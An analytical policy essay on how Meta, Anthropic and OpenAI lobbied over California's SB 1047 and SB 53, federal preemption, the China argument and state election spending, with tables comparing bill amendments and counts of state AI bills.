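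The reasoning is that developers around the world tend to build on the best free model. Their tools and products then depend on that model, which gives its maker influence over what comes next. If American companies cannot publish their models, developers will use Chinese ones instead.

Chinese developers can also download American models, an obvious objection that Zuckerberg tried to answer in a July 2024 essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He wrote that America's adversaries are good at espionage, that a model fits on a thumb drive, and that most technology companies could not stop a determined thief. Keeping models closed would therefore deny them to universities and startups but probably not to the Chinese government. This argument is reasonable for a state with capable spies. It is weaker for terrorists or lone attackers, whom SB 1047 was also meant to protect against, because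 they could download an open model but would struggle to steal a closed one.

Meta made the China argument again in March 2025, when the Trump administration asked for suggestions for its AI Action Plan. The company wrote in its submission that open models were "essential for the U.S. to win the AI race against China", according to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*. Meta also warned that export controls on these models would let Chinese companies such as DeepSeek set the standard for the rest of the world. DeepSeek had released a powerful open-weight model two months earlier, but Platformer pointed out that Meta had wanted the same policies before most people had heard of DeepSeek.

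Meta addressed state rules in a separate part of its submission, warning that fragmented rules would raise compliance costs and stifle innovation, according to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*.

Meta could have connected the two points. Anyone can copy an open model once its weights are online, so Meta can't release one in some states and withhold it from others. A strict law in California, where Meta has its headquarters, could therefore keep the model from people in the other forty-nine states and developers abroad. A closed developer can more easily block users in one state and keep serving the rest. Meta had a better reason than OpenAI to want a federal decision, because a single state could end up setting national policy on open models. But this is an argument for Congress to decide what developers must do before they publish a powerful model, and Meta was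 urging the federal government not to restrict open models either.

### Llama in Chinese military research

In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some at the People's Liberation Army's leading research academy, had used an early Llama model to build a tool called ChatBIT. They had fine-tuned the model on about 100,000 records of military dialogue so that it could gather intelligence and help with operational decisions.

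Meta told Reuters that any use of its models by the Chinese military was unauthorised and broke its rules. It also said one outdated American model was irrelevant when China was investing more than a trillion dollars to overtake the United States in AI. Joelle Pineau, who then led Meta's AI research, doubted that such a small set of records could have added much to the model.

Meta was probably right that this project mattered little. The model had 13 billion parameters, about a thirtieth as many as the largest Llama 3.1, and Reuters did not establish that the army had used ChatBIT. But the licence's ban on military use did not stop the researchers.

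The reply is also in tension with Meta's warnings about the race. If China's own spending makes an American open model irrelevant, then withholding the next one would do little to advance China's capabilities either. Meta could answer that it meant developers in other countries, who might choose between Llama and a Chinese model. That distinction is fair, but it makes open models matter more for commercial and cultural influence than for military strength.

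Within days of the Reuters report, Meta announced it was making Llama available to American defence and security agencies, with help from companies including Amazon, Microsoft and IBM. Meta's *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (2024) described this as a way to establish American open-source standards in "the global race for AI leadership". Platformer noted that Meta's submission to the White House four months later did not mention the Chinese researchers.

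The Trump administration sided with Meta on open models. Its July 2025 action plan encouraged their development, although some policymakers had criticised the company over the Chinese military research, according to Semafor. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, praised the plan in Axios' *Inside the AI race*, a sponsored interview. He said Meta and other companies had published safety frameworks to reassure policymakers about the risks, but that the country was "just going to have to win the race on AI".

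### Money for state elections

The federal government had accepted Meta's argument for open models but had not stopped the states from legislating. In July 2025 the Senate voted down a moratorium on state AI laws, and within three months Meta had set up two super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. They were the American Technology Excellence Project, for races around the country, and Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across (META) California.

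Meta said it wanted to counter a flood of burdensome AI bills from state governments, according to AllSides' *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates* (2026). It had turned the patchwork argument and a version of the China argument into a campaign message. Brian Rice, a vice president for public policy, complained of a "growing patchwork of inconsistent regulations" and said Meta would support candidates who defended American leadership in technology.

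Two more committees followed, Forge the Future Project for Republicans and Making Our Tomorrow for Democrats, The Decoder reported in *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians*. Meta committed $65 million across the four committees, its largest political investment so far. According to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), Meta ran them separately from Leading the Future, a super PAC funded by OpenAI's president and investors.

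Forge the Future spent more than $1.2 million in Texas before the March 2026 Republican primaries. According to Texas Scorecard, about $495,000 of that supported Kelly Hancock, a candidate for comptroller, the state's chief financial officer. The Texas Tribune (2026) noted that Meta owns data centres in Texas, where officials have argued over whether to regulate them.

In Illinois, Meta gave Making Our Tomorrow $750,000 to support four Democrats in state House primaries. Rallies' *Meta Pours $750K into Illinois Primaries Ahead of Social Media Tax Vote* listed the issues the winners were likely to face, none of which concerns catastrophic risk: taxes on social media, a two-year halt to tax incentives for data centres, and limits on the algorithms companies can use on children.

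Paul Kendrick was the only one of the four to win, taking the 12th District with 47.8 per cent of the vote, while Adam Braun and Aja Kearney lost, according to Cozen O'Connor Public Strategies' *Illinois Insights Special Edition* (2026). Jaime Andrade, the incumbent, lost the nomination to Miguel Alvelo Rivera, whose victory United Working Families celebrated in its *Statement on the 2026 Primary Election Results* (2026).

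Meta had more success in California. It and Google provided most of the money for another committee, California Leads, which spent $17 million supporting moderate Democrats against more left-wing ones (Wolffe, 2026, *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires' spending in down-ballot races*). In one Assembly district near Los Angeles, outside groups spent $9.2 million before the June primary to attack Ada Briceño, a labour leader, and promote Mark Pulido, a city councillor. Most of that money came from Meta, Google, Airbnb and a cryptocurrency billionaire. Pulido won the seat, and Briceño blamed the spending for her defeat.

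At least nine Democrats with business backing won seats in the legislature that November. Some of them would probably have won anyway, since analysts said in KQED's *Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins* that technology money had mostly succeeded in safe Democratic districts. The party would have held those seats whichever Democrat ran, but the spending could still decide which Democrat won them.

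Technology interests supplied at least a fifth of the money that outside groups raised for California's legislative races, according to *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (Johnson and Kimelman, 2026). The industry defended itself by saying it was standing up for its interests like any other group. It had many bills to lobby on, since California legislators were considering more than 50 to regulate AI, by a count Route Fifty (2026) cited.

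Meta's national committee returned $22 million to the company in July and August 2026, and its California committee returned $3 million. The New York Times reported the refunds, according to *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026). A spokesperson called them "adjustments" and would not explain further.

Meta's campaign spending is poor evidence of its views on frontier safety laws, because the company was also concerned about data centres, social media taxes and children's safety rules. The spending is also an odd way to fix a patchwork of state laws. Electing friendly legislators in Texas, Illinois and California may produce fewer or lighter laws, but only Congress can give developers a single national standard.

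### A milder response to SB 53

Meta has not opposed every state law on frontier AI. When Newsom signed SB 53, California's successor to SB 1047, in September 2025, a Meta spokesperson called it a positive step towards balanced regulation. Less than a week earlier, Meta had complained about inconsistent state rules when it launched its national super PAC.

SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It omits the provisions that had threatened Llama, which were a duty to take reasonable care over modified copies and a ban on releasing a dangerous model. This suggests that Meta had objected more to liability than to state regulation itself.

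In September 2026, Zuckerberg and other technology executives signed Trump's White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which asks companies to police themselves. Anastasakos reported that the accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding".

By then Meta had also become less committed to open models. Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that the company would have to be careful about what it released openly as AI approached superintelligence, meaning systems far more capable than people. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its new superintelligence group, and kept its weights private, though it hoped to release later versions openly. Meta can monitor, patch or withdraw Muse Spark, as OpenAI can with its own models, so Sherman's complaint about copies beyond a developer's control does not apply to that model.

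## Anthropic's two letters on SB 1047

While OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and Meta criticised it, Anthropic offered terms on which it would support the bill. Anthropic (2024) set out these terms on 23 July in a letter from Hank Dempsey, who led its state and local policy, to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Dempsey wrote that the company did not support the bill as it stood. It would do so if the legislature made every change he listed, and "may or may not" if it made only some. Wiener then made many of the changes, and on 21 August Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably exceeded its costs.

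### What Anthropic wanted changed

Dempsey was commenting on the 3 July text, which was stricter in several ways than the bill that later passed. Under that version, a new Frontier Model Division would have issued safety standards, charged fees and collected developers' safety protocols. A senior officer of each developer would have had to certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury. From 2026, the Attorney General could have sought the bill's fines for any violation, even one that hurt no one.

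Dempsey accepted what he called the bill's "safety core", that any company training a model that cost more than $100 million should publish a safety framework, be honest about it and have a reason to make it work. But he did not want the state to decide what went into the framework. Anthropic had spent months writing its own, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which was the first in the industry and less than a year old. When the company first applied the policy to a product launch, it found many ambiguities in the text. Dempsey thought a state agency with no experience of building frontier models could easily be wrong about what prevents a catastrophe, and developers would then have to follow its mistaken requirements.

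He proposed that each company decide what its own framework contains. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only if a company failed to publish or follow its framework, lied about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. After a catastrophe, a company would share liability if its framework fell short of best practice and that failing materially contributed to the harm, even if someone else had misused the model.

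Suppose a developer publishes a framework that calls for a single easy test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon. The developer follows the framework and describes it honestly, and the model passes. Under the July text, the Attorney General could have sued at once, arguing that one easy test gave no "reasonable assurance" of safety. Under Anthropic's proposal, the Attorney General could not have sued until harm occurred, unless the danger was imminent. If a terrorist later used the model to build a weapon, a court would compare the test with other developers' tests and could hold the company liable.

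### Why a model is not like a laptop

Dempsey defended this shared liability by contrasting AI models with laptops. If a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, courts don't hold the manufacturer responsible, because it has no realistic way to prevent the misuse. But an AI developer can train a model to refuse destructive tasks and to resist people who try to misuse it. Dempsey concluded that developers have a duty to investigate potentially catastrophic uses of their models and to take reasonable measures against them.

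The difference is partly one of degree. A laptop maker could install software that watches for suspicious activity, but it would have to infer a plot from scattered files and searches. A plotter who wants a model's help, however, has to ask for it. The comparison fits closed models best, because users can remove the refusals from an open-weight model.

Anthropic's own proposal also has a problem, because developers would have to investigate before release, but the state would enforce that duty mainly after people had died. Dempsey answered that nobody yet knew what a good investigation looked like. A court would have the same difficulty after a catastrophe, although it would know what had gone wrong and could compare the developer with its competitors. *Re: Anthropic's Suggested SB-1047 Amendments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questioned whether courts, which would almost certainly lack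 experts in the field, would judge a framework's quality any better than the proposed division.

### When a developer cannot pay

Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. A commenter on the LessWrong post imagined a developer worth $5 billion. If its model caused $1 billion of damage, the developer could pay, and would have good reason to prevent it. If the damage came to $400 billion, the developer would go bankrupt and the victims would bear nearly all of the loss. Its owners would lose $5 billion, the same as in a disaster that cost $5 billion, so they would have no financial reason to guard more carefully against the larger one. The commenter wanted penalties for creating the risk, like those nuclear plants face for unsafe practices even when no accident follows.

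Another reader suggested compulsory insurance. An insurer would charge a careless developer more from the start, so the developer would pay for its carelessness before any disaster. This depends on insurers being able to price a kind of event that has never happened.

Dempsey also argued that his approach should appeal to honest sceptics of catastrophic risk, who could choose "at their own peril" not to guard against dangers they did not believe in. However, if the sceptics were wrong, much of the harm would fall on other people.

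### Which changes Wiener made

Wiener announced his amendments on 15 August. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* quoted him as saying he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" and believed he had addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and many others in the industry. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, explained the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The table compares Dempsey's main requests with the text the California Legislature passed at the end of the month.

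| Anthropic's request | Outcome | The bill in late August |
|---|---|---|
| Limit pre-harm enforcement to missing or ignored frameworks, false statements and imminent catastrophic risk | Partly adopted | Fines only for actual harm or imminent risk, but injunctions for any violation |
| Make the quality of a framework a factor in judging reasonable care | Adopted | Courts consider its quality and how well the developer followed it |
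| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Partly adopted | No division, but an existing state agency takes over its main powers |
| Drop criminal penalties and references to perjury | Adopted | An annual statement of compliance, with no new crime |
| Drop uniform pricing for models and computing power | Adopted | No pricing rules |
| Drop identity checks on large cloud customers | Refused | Cloud companies must still make them |
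| Protect only whistleblowers who report false statements about a framework or failures to follow it | Refused | Protection also covers reports of unreasonable risk where the company has broken no law |
| Remove contractors from the whistleblower rules | Partly adopted | Contractors may use the developer's complaints process, but still cannot silence their workers |
| Publish a redacted framework instead of filing it with the division | Adopted | The Attorney General can also demand the full text |
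| Relax the demand for precise, repeatable tests | Partly adopted | Details due before release instead of before training |
| Let outsiders test a model before the developer has finished its own assessment | Adopted | An exception for reasonable evaluation |
| Secure a dangerous model's weights instead of deleting them | Partly adopted | No mention of deletion, but no securing rule either |
| Exclude authorised military and intelligence operations from "critical harm" | Partly adopted | An exemption only where duties strictly conflict with a federal contract |
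| Remove the catch-all category of "other grave harms" | Refused | The category stays |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | Refused | 72 hours |

The July text set only a computing threshold for fine-tuned models. Anthropic asked for a spending threshold of $10 million or 10 per cent of the original model's cost, whichever was greater. Wiener adopted the $10 million minimum but not the percentage, which would have raised the threshold to $100 million for a model that cost $1 billion.

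Under the July version of the bill, the Attorney General could seek fines even if no harm had occurred, but a court could order a shutdown or other injunction only if a model had caused harm or posed an imminent risk. The August text moved that condition from injunctions to fines. The Attorney General could still have sued over dangerous practices before a catastrophe, contrary to what Silicon Republic reported. But a judge would still have needed a serious reason to intervene because, as Calvin pointed out, California courts already grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury.

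Wiener also replaced the duty to provide "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe with a duty to take "reasonable care". This shifted the test from how confident a developer could be in the result to how the developer behaved. A developer that ran sensible tests but missed a danger nobody could have foreseen would have a better defence under the new standard.

Other amendments made the bill stricter. The July version required annual audits from 2028, and the final version moved that date up to 2026. The state would also have set binding rules for auditors, who could face penalties for misleading reports. Developers would have had to publish redacted versions of their audits.

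### Amodei's letter to Newsom

In his letter of 21 August (Anthropic, 2024), Amodei called the amended bill "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". That is fair if every request counts equally, but Anthropic had got most of what it wanted on fines and the new agency, the two issues it had argued at greatest length. He wrote that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", but added that "we are not certain of this".

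Dario Amodei thought SB 1047's main benefit was making every frontier developer adopt a safety framework and be honest about it. Some companies still had no framework, others had been vague about theirs, and no rule specifically prohibited companies from misleading the public about their safety tests. He also liked that the bill tied a company's liability to the quality of its framework, which he expected to push companies to spend more on research into reducing risk.

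Amodei's main remaining worry was auditing. The bill would have required developers to commission audits, but not to follow the auditors' recommendations. Auditors would have judged, under rules set by the state agency, whether a developer had taken reasonable care. Amodei feared that the agency might use those rules to dictate safety practices, which Anthropic had wanted to prevent by having the division abolished. He thought this unlikely but found the wording ambiguous. He also saw room for overreach in the Attorney General's power to seek injunctions.

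Amodei was more open to regulation than Dempsey had been. He acknowledged that publishing frameworks would not be enough, because a company could publish a very weak one and face only public disapproval. He wanted stronger incentives, perhaps through liability, insurance or private regulators, and thought detailed rules might make sense in as little as two or three years, once the industry had learned what worked.

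He also wrote that serious misuse might become possible in as little as one to three years, so dangerous models could arrive before anyone was ready to write detailed rules for them. That is a reason for the state to start learning early, by examining frameworks and hiring people who understand them. The division that Anthropic wanted to abolish could have done some of that work.

### The argument from congressional delay

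On the same day, OpenAI told Wiener that frontier safety rules should come from the federal government. Amodei partly agreed. He wrote that catastrophic risks "relate to national security and might be best handled at the federal level", but he doubted that Congress would act before serious misuse became possible. The two companies therefore disagreed less about which level of government should ideally regulate than about what to do until Congress acted.

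Amodei answered the argument about expertise by saying that California could use federal guidance in its own rules. The US AI Safety Institute was likely to publish guidance on national-security risks, drawing on its work with Anthropic and other companies. Published guidance would not have solved the problem of secret test results, though.

Anthropic had, however, asked the legislature to exclude military and intelligence operations that served US national-security objectives from the definition of critical harm, so that a company would not be liable when the government lawfully used force. Dempsey wrote that any debate about such uses belonged at the federal level, which is responsible for foreign and defence policy. This was a much narrower claim than OpenAI's. A state court would have to judge a federal military decision if the Pentagon used a model in an attack, but it would only have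 to judge whether a private company was careful if a criminal used the same model to make a nerve agent.

More than two years later, Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI safety, so Amodei's doubts about it had so far proved right. Anthropic (2025) repeated the argument when it endorsed SB 53, writing that advances in AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington".

### How much the forecast matters

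How long a state rule stays in force depends on how likely Congress is to replace it. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that serious misuse becomes possible within three years, and that Congress either replaces the state rule with a federal law after one year or does nothing. If the chance that Congress acts is 20 per cent, the state rule is in force for an average of 2.6 of those three years (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 3). If the chance is 80 per cent, the average is 1.4 years.

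Suppose also that a good rule lowers the yearly chance of a $10 billion catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth $100 million a year. For simplicity, this ignores the cost of complying with a good rule. A bad rule prevents nothing and wastes $100 million a year. A rule with a 30 per cent chance of being bad is worth $40 million a year on average (0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100), while one with a 60 per cent chance loses $20 million a year. The totals below are these figures multiplied by the number of years the rule lasts.

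| Illustrative chance that the state rule is bad | 20% chance that Congress acts | 80% chance that Congress acts |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Gain of $104 million | Gain of $56 million |
| 60% | Loss of $52 million | Loss of $28 million |

In this example, the chance that Congress acts affects the size of the gain or loss but not which of the two occurs, because a rule worth having for three years is also worth having for one. Whether the state rule produces a gain or a loss depends on its quality and the size of the danger. If a good rule lowered the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, it would be worth $10 million a year, and even with a 30 per cent chance of being bad, the rule would lose $23 million a year on average.

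Congress's speed matters more if the rule is expensive to set up. In the case with a 30 per cent chance of a bad rule, adding a one-off cost of $70 million means the state rule gains $34 million if Congress probably won't act and loses $14 million if it probably will. The rule breaks even at a 62.5 per cent chance that Congress acts. Large set-up costs would therefore have strengthened OpenAI's argument for waiting, but many frontier developers already had safety frameworks, and Amodei thought the bill's burden was probably feasible for companies like his.

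These calculations leave out the possibility that a state law makes Congress more likely to act, as California's car emissions rules did. They also treat each year as equally dangerous. If the danger came only in the third year, a state rule that Congress replaced after one year would impose costs with no benefit, so the forecast would matter more.

The example also helps explain why Anthropic could withhold support in July and cautiously approve of the bill in August without changing its mind about Congress. In Anthropic's view, Wiener's amendments had made a bad rule less likely, and less harmful if one were adopted.

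### Critics on both sides

People who wanted a stronger law accused Anthropic of weakening the bill. Max Tegmark, president of the AI-risk campaign group the Future of Life Institute, said the company was trying to gut the regulator and prevent enforcement until after a catastrophe. He compared this to banning the Food and Drug Administration from requiring clinical trials. Tegmark overstated the request, since Dempsey's proposal would have let the state act against broken promises and imminent dangers. But his comparison would fit any company that wrote a weak safety framework and followed it. Consumer Watchdog, a California advocacy group, noted that the changes loosened legal liability but thought the bill's basic structure was still intact.

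The concessions won over few of the bill's opponents. OpenAI, Meta, the startup investor Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz still opposed it, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation*. But Wiener could now point to a frontier developer that thought the bill was workable, which made it harder for others to claim that nobody could comply.

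Anthropic would have helped more if it had asked Newsom to sign the bill. Amodei described the August letter only as an attempt to inform the governor's decision, though Campus Technology reported it as an announcement of support. The July letter had "SUPPORT IF AMENDED" in its subject line, while the August one gave no position there. Amodei may have been unsure, and Anthropic had never promised to support a partly amended bill. But Newsom could only sign the bill or veto it, and a company that thought the benefits likely exceeded the costs had reason to recommend signing. A commenter on *What is up with Anthropic's public communications?*, another LessWrong post, complained that Anthropic had joined TechNet, a trade group that opposed SB 1047.

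The opposite suspicion is that Anthropic wanted a law that would burden its rivals more than itself. It supported requiring developers to have safety frameworks, as it already did, and sought to relax the reporting deadline and narrow the whistleblower rules, both of which would have required it to do more. Amodei was fairly open about this in his letter, writing that Anthropic, as a company that invested heavily in safety, thought it important to encourage the same attitude across the industry. However, Anthropic also asked for developers to share liability when others misused their models. That could have cost it far more than writing a framework, though a company that expects to be more careful than its rivals has less to fear from such a rule.

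Anthropic's request to drop identity checks on cloud customers is harder to separate from its commercial interests. Amazon and Alphabet, two of its backers, rent out computing power and would have had to make those checks. Dempsey did not mention this connection in the letter, and wrote that the checks duplicated federal requirements and had little to do with developer safety. The Commerce Department had proposed similar checks for foreign customers in January 2024 but had not finalized them. Wiener kept the state requirement.

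In 2026, opponents of regulation still thought Anthropic wanted too much government. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reported that Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had criticized Amodei's ideas by comparing them to the state offices that license drivers. Yet in 2024, Anthropic had asked California to remove the Frontier Model Division, the closest thing to such an office in SB 1047.

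## OpenAI's 2025 requests for preemption and the China argument

In January 2025 Trump ordered his staff to draw up an AI Action Plan. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public for suggestions, and OpenAI replied on 13 March. Kwon's letter against SB 1047 had relied mostly on the federal government's security expertise and said little about China. The new letter, from Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, emphasized China much more. Lehane (2025) listed American state laws among China's strategic advantages, arguing that they are "easier to enforce with domestic AI companies" and could burden those companies enough to weaken the economy and national security.

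The other advantages on Lehane's list were the Chinese government's power to direct money, energy and talent into AI, its Belt and Road programme of building infrastructure abroad, and its freedom to ignore copyright. He argued, much as he did about state laws, that Chinese developers would train on copyrighted work whatever the law said, so American developers needed to be free to do it too. OpenAI was then defending lawsuits from newspapers and authors over training on their work. The same argument could apply to almost any rule that binds American companies but not Chinese ones, including privacy law and the minimum wage. Its strength depends on how much the particular rule burdens companies and what it protects.

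### The trade offered to Washington

Lehane proposed that companies voluntarily tell the government what they knew about AI's risks and let federal experts test their models at secure sites. An office in the Commerce Department, perhaps a remodelled AI Safety Institute, would be their "front door" to the security agencies. In return, the companies would get classified intelligence about threats, an easier route to government contracts, and protection from liability, including preemption of state rules on frontier model security. His example of such a rule was SB 1047, which Newsom had already vetoed.

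Kwon had wanted federal rules to replace state ones. Lehane wanted the state rules removed but proposed no binding federal rules in their place, since companies would take part on a "purely voluntary" basis. If federal testers found that a participating company's new model could help a novice make a nerve agent, Lehane's plan would not have required the company to act on the finding. The company could have released the model anyway and kept its protection from state law. SB 1047 would have barred the release while an unreasonable risk remained.

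He also complained about far more bills than he asked Congress to override. He wanted relief from the "781 and counting" AI bills that states had proposed that year, a figure from MultiState's tracker, but the preemption he described covered only frontier model security. He acknowledged in a footnote that preemption would require an act of Congress, so the White House could support his main request but not grant it.

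The office received more than 8,700 submissions, according to TechTarget's *Google, OpenAI target state laws in AI action plan*. In its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), dated the same day as Lehane's, Google also asked for preemption of state laws on frontier models, which it called "properly a federal prerogative". It also made the patchwork argument, warning that fragmented rules would slow AI development. Google discussed global competition and Chinese patents elsewhere in the document, but did not mention China in its passage on state laws. It asked for a "unified national framework" for frontier models without explaining what the framework should require of developers, and it offered no testing in exchange for preemption.

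Just Security, an online law and policy journal, compared the main submissions. The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, asked for preemption, as did OpenAI and Google. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, also warned about fragmented state rules, but it proposed keeping the AI Safety Institute and having it provide federal standards. Anthropic also wanted to keep the institute, and to give it statutory powers.

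### What the Action Plan adopted

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. The plan recommended keeping AI-related federal money from states with "burdensome AI regulations". In the same sentence, it said the government should "not interfere with states' rights to pass prudent laws", as quoted in *White House unveils AI Action Plan* from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The plan did not ask Congress to preempt state laws, and it included no liability protection for companies that agreed to testing.

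CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from a Washington think tank, describes the two steps the plan recommended. The White House budget office would work with agencies to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when awarding money, and the Federal Communications Commission would examine whether state AI rules interfered with its work. Under the first step, a state could keep its law if it was willing to lose the money. The second step was unlikely to affect frontier safety laws much, because the commission regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, and requiring companies to publish a safety framework would rarely interfere with that work.

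The administration had accepted Lehane's argument about competition with China more fully than his request for preemption. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Action Plan Proposes Defunding States With Regulations* (2025) reported that Trump wanted to minimise AI regulation to make the country more competitive with China. OpenAI also got something close to the single federal point of contact it had requested, since CAISI had become the industry's main contact for testing, but taking part did not shield companies from state law. The White House first recommended that Congress preempt state AI laws in March 2026, a year after Lehane had asked, in the legislative proposals that CSIS describes.

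### The letter to Newsom

By August 2025, the Senate had rejected a moratorium on state AI laws, and California's legislature was considering SB 53. On 11 August, Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, asked Newsom for deemed compliance, under which California would treat a frontier developer as meeting its requirements if the developer had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI or had a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI. OpenAI expected to qualify itself, because it had just announced that it would sign the code and had already committed to working with CAISI.

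It is reasonable to spare companies from writing the same safety plan twice. CSIS found that the EU's rules cover more models, risks and harms than any current state law, so a company that followed the EU code would do much of what California wanted. But Lehane asked for companies to get credit for signing the code, whether or not they followed it. Under his proposal, a company that signed the code and then broke it would still have complied with California law, and only European officials could have acted.

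A CAISI agreement is a poorer substitute. It lets federal experts test a model for dangerous capabilities, which, as Lehane pointed out, a state cannot do as well. But it does not require a company to publish a safety framework or protect employees who report a danger. Either side can also withdraw, because the agreement is voluntary.

In March, Lehane objected that some state bills copied European regulation, but in August he offered European regulation as a replacement for state law. OpenAI had a practical reason, since it planned to follow the European code anyway and wanted to avoid a second set of duties. But any concern that safety rules slow American companies while China catches up would also apply to European rules.

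Near the end of the letter, Lehane wrote that Chinese companies were "unlikely to abide by US state laws" and would benefit from inconsistent rules that burdened their American competitors. He asked Newsom to imagine the Space Race if regulations had held back California's aerospace industry. He also warned against an AI version of the California Environmental Quality Act, a 1970 law that OpenAI blamed for making housing much harder to build.

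OpenAI (2025) announced the letter in a post the next day and asked the state to exempt smaller developers. "Large firms can absorb those costs," the company wrote, while "early-stage teams often cannot." This admission weakens the China argument considerably, because the American companies competing with China at the frontier are mostly large firms. SB 53, which Newsom signed the following month, included a much narrower form of deemed compliance than Lehane had requested.

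### How many bills concerned frontier safety

The 781 bills Lehane cited covered all kinds of AI policy. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, sorted the early 2025 bills into groups such as chatbots, hiring and data centres. Its examples of frontier safety bills were California's SB 53, one bill in Illinois and one in Rhode Island.

*The State of State AI*, which Gluck, Do and Rice (2025) wrote for the Future of Privacy Forum, gave a fuller count in October. It found 210 bills in 42 states that could affect private companies, leaving out bills that only mentioned AI in passing, changed criminal codes or had little effect on industry. It classed 2.9 per cent of the 210 as bills on frontier or foundation models and 5.4 per cent as AI safety bills, or about 17 in all if the groups did not overlap. That is roughly 2 per cent of Lehane's 781.

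Winters and Weiland (2025) wrote *Debunking The Deregulators* for the Consumer Federation of America, which supports regulation. They counted the bills using a Vanderbilt University database that included anything on AI, and compared that database with a tracker that listed only general rules for private companies.

| What the count included in 2025 | Bills | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Any state bill on AI (Winters and Weiland) | 1,065 | 219 |
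| Bills that could affect private companies (Gluck and colleagues) | 210 | 20 |
| General rules for private companies (Winters and Weiland) | 56 | 6 |
| Frontier model and AI safety bills (Gluck and colleagues) | About 17 | 2 |

The two bills in the last row are SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which were both awaiting a governor's signature when Gluck and colleagues finished counting. Dean Ball, who had opposed SB 1047 and later advised Trump's White House on AI, reached a similar view. In *What's up with the States?*, a post in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he wrote that only several dozen of the year's 1,000 bills would really regulate anything, and that SB 53 and RAISE were the only frontier safety bills he knew of. He missed a few, including bills in Illinois and Rhode Island.

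These counts show that the 781 figure was a poor measure of the burden on frontier developers. They don't settle the China argument, though, because a single severe law in California could slow every large American developer.

### Chinese models under state law

A state law can cover a Chinese company, because SB 53, like SB 1047, is not limited to developers based in California. JD Supra, a legal publisher, expected the state to apply SB 53 to companies that sell AI products in California, as it does with its other laws.

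The threshold of 10^26 computing operations at first excluded the best-known Chinese models. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment noted that DeepSeek's latest models fell below it, although CAISI had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Training DeepSeek-V3, the model on which the company built R1, took roughly 3.3 × 10^24 operations, about a thirtieth of the threshold. This estimate multiplies V3's 37 billion active parameters by the 14.8 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, it was trained on, and by the approximately six operations that training takes per parameter per token.

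An American model of that size would also be exempt. But a threshold based on computing power favours developers who get good results with less of it, as export controls on chips have pushed Chinese companies to do. Legislators can adjust for this. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed also counted a model as a frontier model if its developer had trained it on a frontier model's outputs, which is called distillation, and had spent more than $5 million on computing (Gluck and colleagues reproduce the definition). That could have included a Chinese model trained on ChatGPT's answers, though most of the act's duties applied only to large developers.

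Lehane was right that enforcement would be harder against a Chinese company. California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. American courts can reach OpenAI's headquarters and bank accounts. But California might win a case against a Chinese company with no offices or money in the United States and be unable to collect, since courts rarely enforce another country's fines.

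States have more leverage over a Chinese product when it depends on American companies. In February 2025 the Texas Attorney General opened a privacy investigation into DeepSeek and demanded documents about its app from Apple and Google. Those companies can remove the app from their stores, but they cannot remove open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

Many Americans use Chinese models through an American company that runs a downloaded copy. SB 53 and RAISE impose duties only on the developer, as CSIS points out, so the company running the copy has none. Chan and O'Brien reported in *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (Associated Press, July 2026) that Chinese models were gaining American users because they were cheap and efficient. Lehane's argument has a basis in this market, because OpenAI has to pay for compliance and its Chinese competitor may not have to.

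Preemption would relieve OpenAI of the burden of state rules but add no regulation of the Chinese model. Congress or a state could instead extend some duties to large companies that offer such models commercially. The federal government could go further than a state by restricting transactions with the Chinese developer. That power is a better reason for federal action than the one Lehane gave.

### China's rules for its own developers

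China also regulates its AI developers. Since August 2023, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* have required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a service that could influence opinion. Under a technical standard from February 2024, developers were to test their models with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and a model had to refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it was supposed to refuse. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

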